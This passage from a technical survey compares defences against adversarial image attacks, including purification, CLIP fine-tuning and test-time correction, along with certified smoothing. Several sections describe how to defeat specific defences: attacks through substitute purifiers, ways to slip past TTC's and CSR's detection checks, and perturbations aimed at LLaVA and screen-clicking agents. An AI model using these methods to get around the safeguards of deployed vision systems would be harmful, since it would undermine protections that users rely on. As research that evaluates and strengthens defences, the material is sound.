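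Accuracy under DiffAttack rose from the original 46.88% to between 55% and 62% when Du and colleagues saved the attacked pictures and purified them again. They attribute the difference to stopping the attack at the first wrong answer, which may only have been an unlucky random draw. They also ran their own attack three times on the same 60 pictures. Accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58% with one purification, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50, so averaging makes the measurement more stable.

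The strict rule can be fair, however, when an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs only one failure. *Keep It Real* gives both kinds of figure for an attack on Lee and Kim's own purifier, shortened to nine diffusion steps so that exact gradients would fit in memory. The attack ran for 100 PGD steps at 8/255 on 64 ImageNet pictures that were initially classified correctly. On average, 28.1% were still classified correctly over the second half of the attack, but only 14.1% were classified correctly at every step. Adjusted for clean accuracy, these figures are about 20% and 10%.

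### Attacking through a substitute purifier

The attacker may not need the exact purifier at all. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through a simple diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, using 40 PGD steps and five draws per step. They then tried the same perturbations on eight other cleaning methods in front of a ResNet-50. The test used 500 ImageNet-style pictures and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of pictures that each pipeline misclassified:

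| Cleaning step | Defence-unaware PGD | Attack through the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The last three are diffusion purifiers from 2024 and 2025. The figures include pictures that the pipeline misclassifies without an attack, about 5% for DiffPure and 11% for JPEG. Even so, an attacker who knows only that some purifier is in place can defeat most of these pipelines in about 2.3 minutes per picture.

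The attack's success depends on the choice of substitute. Perturbations computed through the averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure on only 7.4% of pictures, because a strong purifier removes changes that a weak one lets through. All the pipelines used the same ResNet-50, to which the attacker had full access, so the experiment did not test attacks in which the classifier is also unknown.

DiffBreak, another recent attack on diffusion purifiers, limits how different the picture looks, as measured by a learned perceptual distance, rather than the change to each pixel value, so its results do not belong in a ranking at 8/255. When Wang and colleagues set its perceptual limit to match the distance of their own perturbations, it fooled the DiffPure pipeline on 53.0% of pictures.

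### Newer purifiers

Developers of some newer designs report higher robustness, and how much those results mean depends on how they attacked their own designs. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure does. The extra noise hides the perturbation better but would normally destroy the object as well. To prevent this, each early denoising step also pulls the picture towards a target, the input plus a random vector with a minimum and maximum length. The minimum keeps the result from copying the input, and any perturbation in it, too closely.

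They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their sampler needs at most 38 time steps, so they could compute full gradients through it, which avoids the main fault of DiffPure's original evaluation. They also averaged over 20 draws. However, their PGD test on ImageNet took only 20 steps, and AutoAttack is unreliable against randomised defences. The figure would be more convincing if it held up under an independent attack with more steps.

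Nguyen and colleagues call the result a record for both adversarial training and purification, but it is well below that of the best adversarially trained Swin-L in Bunzel's data.

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. They found that small perturbations greatly change which visible patches the model relies on and make its reconstructions much worse. Their purifier adjusts the input to undo this shift in attention. They report the best results to date on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and describe their tests as adaptive. Because the purifier runs an optimisation for each picture, an adaptive attack has to compute gradients through that optimisation. The energy-based purifier also adjusts its input step by step, and its 54.9% fell when an attack computed those gradients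 exactly.

### JPEG, DiffPure and adversarial training side by side

Guesmi and Shafique compare their filters with all three kinds of defence on two convolutional networks, ResNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and two transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16. The attacks use ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

With JPEG compression at quality 75, ResNet-v2 kept 35% accuracy against defence-unaware PGD, and the other three networks kept between 3% and 8%. At quality 50, ResNet-v2 kept 41%, Inception-v3 38%, ViT-B/16 35% and DeiT-S 19%. Stronger compression therefore helped the transformers considerably, and Inception-v3 did no better than a transformer at quality 75. An adaptive attack using BPDA and 40 steps reduced all four networks to 0%.

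The comparison with adversarial training is much less informative. The adversarially trained ResNet-v2 kept 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a tenth of the figure Mao and colleagues list for a ResNet-50 at the same budget. Inception-v3 kept 2.4% under PGD and 7.3% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should normally be the stronger attack. The study reports no results for adversarially trained transformers. It therefore cannot show that a preprocessing defence beats good adversarial training on either convolutional networks or transformers.

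Guesmi and Shafique's paper also gives no reliable figure for DiffPure. They lacked the memory to compute gradients through the whole purifier. Their results for ResNet-v2, 67.79% without an attack and 40.93% under AutoAttack, are identical to the DiffPure paper's results for a ResNet-50, so they probably come from that paper. Later attacks using exact gradients reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to between 22% and 24%.

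Results from separate studies allow a rough comparison for ResNet-50 at 4/255. Under the strongest attacks, accuracy was less than 1% with JPEG, about 19% with CRDR and 22–24% with DiffPure, compared with 34.9% for adversarial training. NADD's 44.23% is higher than that of adversarial training, if it holds up. There is less evidence on purification for transformers, but JPEG left ViT-B/16 with under 1% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ViT-S of Singh and colleagues reached 48.1% despite being smaller.

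### Adding a compressor to an adversarially trained network

Because the defences work in different ways, combining two might help. *Keep It Real* tests this by placing the compressor CRDR, at high quality and high realism, in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench. Five are ConvNeXts, five are Swin transformers and one combines several classifiers. The PGD attack takes the compressor into account.

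CRDR lowered the accuracy of all 11 networks, both on clean pictures and at every budget. These are the results for four of them:

| Network | Clean, alone | Clean, with CRDR | 4/255, alone | 4/255, with CRDR | 8/255, alone | 8/255, with CRDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (Singh and colleagues) | 77.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse | 78.6% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 57.1% | 44.0% | 36.2% |
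| Swin-B (Xu and colleagues) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 58.6% | 53.6% | 39.2% | 32.9% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 79.0% | 77.1% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 49.4% | 41.7% |

Accuracy fell across all 11 networks, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean pictures, 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255 and 5.1 to 7.8 points at 8/255. The drop was similar for ConvNeXts and Swins. A stronger attack would probably not reverse the result, because more PGD steps greatly reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet with CRDR in front of it, whereas AutoAttack only slightly lowered the adversarially trained networks' scores on the leaderboard.

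The researchers offer two explanations. CRDR may discard features the robust networks rely on, or these networks may have adapted so closely to unaltered photographs and PGD perturbations that they misclassify other inputs. Work by Yin and colleagues suggests a third explanation, that compression preserves the low frequencies, where perturbations against robust networks are concentrated. For the same reason, JPEG should bring little benefit, though the experiment did not test it.

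### Running costs

Unlike adversarial training, preprocessing makes every picture take longer to classify. *Keep It Real* gives times on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and Nguyen and colleagues give times on an H100, a much faster data-centre processor.

| Step | Time per ImageNet picture | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier alone | 0.005 s | RTX 3090 |
| CRDR | 0.015 s | RTX 3090 |
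| NADD | 1.1 s | H100 |
| DiffPure | 4.1 s | H100 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 47 s | H100 |

JPEG compression is faster than any of these purifiers, taking under 0.003 seconds per picture on a desktop computer in the SHIELD tests. CRDR makes classification four times slower. Lee and Kim's purifier made classification more than 7,000 times slower on the RTX 3090 because it runs the diffusion model eight times. Guesmi and Shafique found that DiffPure took up to 17 seconds per picture and used about 7 gigabytes of memory.

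Slow purifiers are also slow to attack, which partly explains why their early scores stood for so long. A full MEFA test of DiffPure on 510 small images took nine days on a workstation. However, an attacker who wants to change the label of a single CIFAR-10-sized image needs only about 18 minutes of computing.

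## Defending CLIP and other vision-language backbones

Many defenders leave CLIP's weights alone and try to repair each input image instead, because retraining the image encoder is expensive and can damage abilities that the developer never tests. A developer can test an ordinary classifier on every class it is meant to recognise, but CLIP has no fixed list of classes. People use the same encoder for anything they can describe in a caption, and many larger systems build on it.

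CLIP needs some defence against adversarial attacks. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP-L/14, a large version whose image encoder is a vision transformer, using ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of only 1/255. Its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 0.6% on ImageNet, and from 69.8% to 1.7% on average across 16 image datasets.

### Why one grey level is enough

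In zero-shot use, class k gets the score u·t_k, where u is the image vector and t_k is the caption vector, both of length 1. An attack that moves u to u′ changes the lead of the correct class y over a rival k by

$$(t_y - t_k)\cdot(u' - u)$$

This is the earlier expression for a frozen backbone, with captions in place of learned weights. Neither CLIP's training nor ordinary training on ImageNet limits how far a small change to the pixels can move u.

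Nie and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to too much dependence on medium and high frequencies, because 89% to 95% of the energy of the loss gradient lay outside the low-frequency band in the four versions they tested. The percentages alone do not establish this, since an evenly spread gradient could produce similar ones. If the low band is a circle of radius 40, the size of the filter in their defence, it covers 10% of the frequencies in a 224×224 picture and 4.5% in a 336×336 one. An even gradient would then have 90% and 95.5% of its energy outside the circle, and the measured values are 89–90% and 94.8%. CLIP's gradient may therefore be roughly flat, like the perturbations that Yin and colleagues measured for an ordinary convolutional network.

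Attacks on separate frequency bands are better evidence. Nie and colleagues found that an attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255. Part of this gap is probably because the low band is small, so the attacker has fewer directions to use. Even a perturbation with a flat spectrum has most of its energy at frequencies where photographs have little, and several test-time defences rely on this.

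### Fine-tuning with and without labels

TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder and uses captions as the labels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\big(\tau\,u_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot t_y\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\tau\,u_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot t_k\big)}\right]$$

Here u_θ is the image vector from the encoder with weights θ, and τ is a fixed multiplier. The attacker changes the image so that its vector moves away from that of the correct caption, and training adjusts θ to move it back. The sum includes only the classes in the fine-tuning set, so the objective does not protect the encoder's ability to tell other classes apart.

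FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses no labels or captions. It keeps a copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one, f_θ, to give attacked pictures the vectors that f₀ gives to the clean ones:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

This objective should suit zero-shot use better. If an attack can move the unit-length image vector by at most η, it can change one class's lead over another by at most η times the distance between their caption vectors. This limit applies to any captions, including ones not used in training, but only for images on which the encoder has learned to restrict the vector's movement. Those may only be images like the ones in the fine-tuning set.

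In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with both objectives on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, and tested the resulting models on 16 other datasets. The attack was ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Encoder | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 57.6% | 0.2% | 61.5% | 2.7% |
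| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 2.9% |
| TeCoA | 70.9% | 48.6% | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 73.6% | 25.5% | 51.0% | 20.0% |

TeCoA gained 13 points of clean accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning and lost 21 points on the others. FARE lost half as much but was also less robust. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other datasets by almost six points, so the narrow training set probably explains part of TeCoA's loss. A later variant, PMG-AFT, adds terms that use the original CLIP as a guide. It did slightly better than TeCoA on the other datasets, with 42.3% clean and 28.8% robust accuracy.

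The robustness does not extend to larger perturbation budgets. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned and attacked at 4/255, average accuracy was 10.0% with TeCoA and 3.7% with FARE.

Using more varied training pictures does not eliminate the loss of accuracy on clean pictures either. Nie and colleagues tested versions of CLIP-L/14 fine-tuned with TeCoA and FARE on the full ImageNet. The original model classified 90.8% of clean food pictures correctly, compared with 36.2% after TeCoA and 49.4% after FARE.

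Adversarial prompt tuning takes less compute because it freezes the image encoder and learns extra text tokens for the captions. This changes t_y and t_k in the expression for the lead but not u′ − u, so it should have the same limit as training only the last layer.

### Averaging and blurring

The simplest test-time defences make fixed changes to the picture. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) classifies several altered copies of each picture and combines the results. Xing and colleagues used nine copies: a mirror image, four crops, and the mirror images of those crops. An attacker who ignores TTE fits the perturbation to one arrangement of pixels, so the perturbation may fail on a shifted or reversed copy.

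TTE did not lower average clean accuracy, which was 61.8%. At an attack budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 2.7% to 33.3%, though with a standard deviation of four points between runs. At 4/255, robust accuracy with TTE was only 7.8%.

A low-pass filter weakens an image's high frequencies directly by taking its Fourier transform, reducing each component according to its frequency, and transforming the result back. Nie and colleagues tested one on CLIP-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP. Average accuracy over the 16 datasets was 34.5% at a perturbation size of 1/255. At 4/255, against 50 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, accuracy was about 19%.

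These studies do not compare JPEG compression or diffusion purification with the other defences. The low-pass filter is the closest substitute for JPEG. In the experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, JPEG made a frozen CLIP encoder easier to fool on food pictures but much harder to fool on attribution, so JPEG's effect on CLIP probably depends on the task.

*CLIPure* (2025) adapts purification to CLIP by cleaning the image vector instead of the pixels. Nie and colleagues list it among defences that draw on diffusion models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor as Probe* that diffusion-based purification adds substantial computation.

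### Counterattacks

Test-time counterattacks (TTC), the method that Xing and colleagues propose, use PGD for defence. They start from an odd property of attacked pictures. If someone adds a little random noise to an attacked picture, its vector moves less than the vector of a clean picture would. Xing and colleagues call this false stability. TTC treats it as a sign of attack and pushes the picture away from its current position:

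1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 and measure how far the vector moves, ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If the result is at least 0.2, classify the picture with the noise still on it and stop.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, keeping δ within 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights that grow by a factor of e² per step, and classify the picture with this average added.

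With two steps, the weights are 2%, 12% and 87%, so the last perturbation dominates. Step 3 does not require the true label, which the defender does not know.

TTC reached 39.2% average robust accuracy at 1/255, with clean accuracy of 59.8%. At 4/255 it needed five steps to reach 20.6%, and the extra steps lowered accuracy on clean images, which fell from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be. Under the stronger 50-step attack that Nie and colleagues used at 4/255, TTC's average accuracy was at most 0.6% on each of four groups of datasets.

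Nie and colleagues argue that TTC fails because it moves the picture away from the attacked position without any idea of where to go. Their own method, contrastive spectral rectification (CSR), uses a blurred copy as a guide:

1. Blur the picture with a low-pass filter to get x_low.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between f(x) and f(x_low). If it is at least 0.85, leave the picture alone.
3. Otherwise, run three rounds of PGD with steps of 2/255, keeping the correction δ within 4/255, to increase

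$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \lambda\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

4. Keep the version with the highest value and classify it.

The first term pulls the picture towards its blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from the attacked position. The filter mainly weakens patterns that repeat at intervals shorter than about six pixels. CLIP classifies the corrected picture, not the blurred one, so it still sees the fine detail.

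On six general datasets, CSR reached 69.8% robust accuracy with both terms, compared with 51.6% using only the pull towards the blurred copy and 44.7% using only the push away.

CSR relies on attacked images being fragile under filtering, while TTC relies on their being stable under random noise. These findings are compatible because a filter removes part of the attacker's perturbation, whereas random noise spreads over all directions and barely changes it.

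CSR is also fast because most clean pictures pass the check in step 2. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, plain CLIP takes 3.4 milliseconds per picture, CSR takes 4.2 on clean pictures and 26 on attacked ones, and TTC takes about 35.

BaP, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses a different check. It edits one layer of the encoder so that the typical effect of an attack produces a strong signal in a direction that clean pictures hardly use, then corrects the flagged pictures with three gradient steps. It raised average accuracy on CLIP-B/16 at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3%, compared with 58.1% for CSR in the study by Nie and colleagues.

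### Results on CLIP-L/14

Nie and colleagues compared most of these defences on CLIP-L/14, again with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Their table also includes R-TPT, which adjusts the captions for each picture at test time and combines the predictions for several altered copies of it.

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
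| None | 69.9% | 0.6% | 69.8% | 1.7% |
| TeCoA | 69.2% | 67.5% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| FARE | 63.9% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 54.6% |
| R-TPT | 71.2% | 60.0% | 68.9% | 60.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 64.2% | 43.2% | 67.9% | 48.0% |
| TTE | 71.5% | 32.4% | 69.6% | 37.4% |
| TTC | 54.7% | 35.8% | 62.6% | 28.7% |
| CSR | 68.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% | 64.6% |

TeCoA ranks first on ImageNet, which it was fine-tuned on. Over all 16 datasets, it falls behind FARE, R-TPT and CSR, mainly because it loses 20 points of clean accuracy. CSR ranks first on average and loses only about one point. R-TPT is close to the top, but on CLIP-B/16 it took 176 milliseconds per image, about 12 times as long as CSR's average over clean and attacked images.

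### Scores that are too good

Some of these results look too high. TeCoA and FARE lose only one or two percentage points of accuracy under attack, and the loss hardly grows with the attack budget. On CLIP-B/16, TeCoA averaged 66.3% on clean pictures from the six general datasets and 65.0% under the stronger attack at 4/255. The best adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which are much larger, lose about 17 points at that budget. In a few cases accuracy rose under attack. For example, CLIP-L/14 with TeCoA classified 10.6% of clean aircraft pictures correctly and 15.1% of attacked ones.

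An attack on the fine-tuned weights should not raise the network's accuracy. Unless the clean and attacked scores come from different samples, Nie and colleagues probably computed the perturbations on the original CLIP and then tested the fine-tuned versions on them. Such a transfer test would overstate the robustness of TeCoA and FARE.

CSR's own scores show a similar pattern. On CLIP-B/16, its average accuracy was 62.9% on clean pictures, 58.1% after ten PGD steps at 1/255, and about 64% after 50 steps at 4/255. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

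This probably happens because the attack uses the true label to push each image away from the correct caption, including images that CLIP would have got wrong anyway. A defence that reverses the push therefore moves the image towards the correct caption. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that the perturbations carry information about the decision boundary, and present this as something CSR can exploit. But an attacker who knew about CSR would not leave this information in the perturbations.

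Results from attacks that differ only in their goal support this explanation. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR kept about 60% accuracy when the attacker pushed images away from the correct caption, 45–47% when the attacker pushed them towards a chosen wrong caption, and 48–50% when the attacker used no captions. FARE kept about 46% under all of these attacks. None of the attacks took CSR into account.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, provide a clearer example. Their defence averages the vectors of ten noisy copies of a picture to get an anchor, f_anc, and then moves the original vector past it:

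$$\tilde f = f(x) + 2\,\big(f_{\text{anc}} - f(x)\big)$$

The defence chooses the amount of noise for each picture. It measures how far the vector moves under weak noise and under stronger noise, and calculates the relative increase, r. It then uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042r, which is about 18 grey levels when r = 1 and about 40 when r = 3. To avoid correcting clean pictures, it adds r to a measure of how much the prediction changes under mild alterations, and corrects only pictures for which the sum is at least 0.7.

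These are average accuracies over 12 datasets for CLIP-B/32, when attacked with ten steps of PGD. AOM is an earlier defence that also uses noisy copies, but with a fixed amount of noise.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 43.2% | 26.4% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
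| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

ReACT-CLIP does no worse at 16/255 than at 1/255, which is a warning sign at such a large budget. Malik and colleagues compute the perturbations for the test-time defences on plain CLIP, before the defence acts. A stronger attack on plain CLIP moves the vector further, which makes the attack easier to detect. Their check detected 93% of attacked pictures at 1/255 and almost all of them from 4/255 upwards. The experiment measures how well the defence undoes a standard attack, but gives little evidence about how it would handle an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

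TeCoA and FARE do very badly at 4/255 in this table, although Nie and colleagues report high accuracy for them at that budget. The two studies used different versions of CLIP and may have used different fine-tuning data, but the gap is also consistent with only one study having attacked the fine-tuned weights.

### Attacks aimed at the test-time defences

The studies of TTC, CSR and ReACT-CLIP all assume an attacker who knows CLIP's weights but not the defence. Malik and colleagues argue that this is realistic because CLIP is public and a company need not reveal the defence it adds. But the code for all three defences is also public. Attackers can also identify some preprocessing steps by querying a system, as Sitawarin and colleagues showed, or craft their attack on a substitute model.

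Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC but report no results for it. The attacker replaces the counterattack with a single step of size η from random noise δ⁰, and uses PGD to maximise

$$L\Big(f\big(x' + \delta^0 + \eta\,\nabla_\delta\|f(x'+\delta^0) - f(x')\|\big),\; t_y\Big)$$

The formula contains a gradient, so an attacker using PGD has to differentiate that gradient. Du and colleagues did this with the energy-based purifier, after retraining it with a smooth activation function. Vision transformers already use smooth activation functions, so CLIP should not need retraining. The attacker would also need EOT, because the starting noise is random.

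Attackers may find it easier to get past the check that decides whether TTC corrects a picture. If random noise moves the picture's vector far enough, TTC makes no correction and classifies the picture with only the noise added. In tests by Xing and colleagues, noise alone raised robust accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.9%, so an attacker who made the vector move that far would face an almost undefended CLIP.

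The corresponding attack on CSR would solve

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), t_y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos\big(f(x'), f(x'_{\text{low}})\big) \ge 0.85$$

Blurring is linear, so the attacker could compute exact gradients through both parts. The perturbation would have to mislead CLIP in much the same way before and after blurring, and would therefore have to rely more on low frequencies. The band experiments suggest that this needs a larger budget, so the attack may be difficult at 1/255 and easier at 4/255 or above. Nie and colleagues report no attack designed around CSR.

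The CSR paper tests an attack that survives blurring. The attack changes the colours of the whole picture by adjusting a curve for each colour channel, and is not limited to a small l∞ budget. CSR kept 3.7% accuracy against it, only slightly more than the 2.2% of undefended CLIP. It kept 57.3% against a visible 32×32 patch in one corner, which blurring weakens.

Test-time defences can also protect a fine-tuned encoder. Adding TTC raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA, and from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE. TTC on the original CLIP did better than either combination, reaching 39.2%. The attacker knew the fine-tuned weights but did not know about TTC. These gains might disappear against an attacker who accounts for TTC, since the compressor in *Keep It Real* lowered the accuracy of robust networks when the attack accounted for it.

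### Systems that are not classifiers

LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP's encoder, is vulnerable to attacks on that encoder. Nie and colleagues attacked it at 16/255 using perturbations computed on the encoder. The attack reduced captioning performance to 21.3% of its level on clean pictures and question answering to 22.6%. CSR raised these figures to 64.3% and 65.6%. The attack was again computed without accounting for CSR, and the test used only 300 pictures.

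JPEG has shown large benefits in at least one system of this kind. Ran and Zhao (2026, *MissClick*) attacked two models that read a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates of a click. At 16/255, the attack made 75.1% of one model's clicks and 72.9% of the other's miss the correct button or field. When the attacker chose where the click should land, the attack succeeded 44.9% and 62.7% of the time. Either JPEG compression or blurring reduced misses to 13–21% and clicks on the attacker's chosen target to 2–5%. Some of the remaining misses are probably the models' own mistakes on altered screenshots, because the defences lowered accuracy by up to five points even without an attack. Ran and Zhao did not account for either defence when computing the attack, so an attacker who did could probably regain much of the lost success, as happened with JPEG on classifiers.

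In *DRIFT* (unrelated to Guesmi and Shafique's defence of the same name), Tae and Lee (2026) attacked a robot-control model by placing a visible patch over 2% of the picture from the robot's wrist camera. The patch made the robot fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. When they limited how far the patch's pixel values could move from their starting values, the attack worked at most 8.2% of the time with limits up to about 13 grey levels, but 97% of the time with a limit of 26. JPEG might therefore stop such an attack by weakening the patch without removing it, but an attacker might restore the attack by making the patch slightly stronger.

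## Guarantees from adding noise and denoising

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies reported so far. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for small l2 changes because it comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated distance. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote.

### The certified radius

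Let f be any classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same answer for every picture whose l2 distance from x is less than

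$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here R is the certified radius, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one centred on x and the other on the attacked picture x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so f cannot vote very differently on them. The defender knows only that the winning class gets a share p of the first cloud, and so has to allow for the f that would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. This worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The share of votes it keeps is

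$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and an attack needs a length of 0.64 to reduce it to 50%.

The proof holds for any f, including a convolutional network, a transformer or a whole pipeline. It also holds however the attacker searches, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone cannot justify a radius larger than the certified one, although a particular network may be robust beyond that radius.

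Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this risk is too high for security-critical uses, and pursues deterministic guarantees by limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input.

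The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the provable radius is at most 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

### How small a radius of 0.64 is

In a 224×224 colour picture, an l2 change of 0.64 spread evenly over all values shifts each value by about 0.4 grey levels. The defender adds noise with σ = 0.5, or about 128 grey levels per value, which is about 300 times as large.

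The usual l∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an l2 norm of up to 6.1, more than nine times this radius. To certify a radius of 6.1 with σ = 0.5, the defender would need more than 10³⁴ noisy copies, even if all the votes agreed. More noise would extend the radius but hide more of the picture. The certificate also covers some changes that the l∞ budget excludes, such as moving a single value by 163 grey levels.

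Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack should not be ranked together, even for the same norm and budget, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's data average 76% under AutoAttack, and one of the smoothed transformers described below has a certified accuracy of 65.5%. A better attack could lower the 76%, but the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy is at least 65.5%, apart from a small statistical error.

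### Removing the defender's own noise

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy pictures, so their votes are split and p is low. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser D in front of it, so each vote is f(D(x + η)). On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%.

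The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known size, not recognise an attack. Salman and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the clean picture, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier gave the denoised picture the same label as the clean one. Fine-tuning left artefacts in the pictures but raised certified accuracy. When they treated the ResNet-50 as a black box and trained the denoiser on substitute networks, certified accuracy was still 31%. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services without access to the underlying models.

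Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model, and the ResNet with BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%.

The defence runs the diffusion model only once per noisy copy, at the step that corresponds to noise of size σ, and uses the resulting estimate of the clean picture. The usual many-step process produces sharper pictures but can add details that belong to a different class. The single-step pictures are blurrier but usually more faithful to the original.

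### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

| Classifier | Source | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on noise | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 with denoiser | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| BEiT-large with diffusion denoiser | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | – |
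| ViT-B/16 with diffusion denoiser | FT-CADIS, 2024 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% |
| Vision transformer, no separate denoiser | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| BEiT-v2 base with diffusion denoiser | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% |

FT-CADIS comes from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024). Its classifier was an open version of CLIP, then trained on ImageNet's classes. The final fine-tuning on denoised pictures changed only about 1% as many parameters as the classifier contains. This step left out pictures in which the denoiser appeared to have replaced the object with something else, because training on them teaches the classifier wrong labels.

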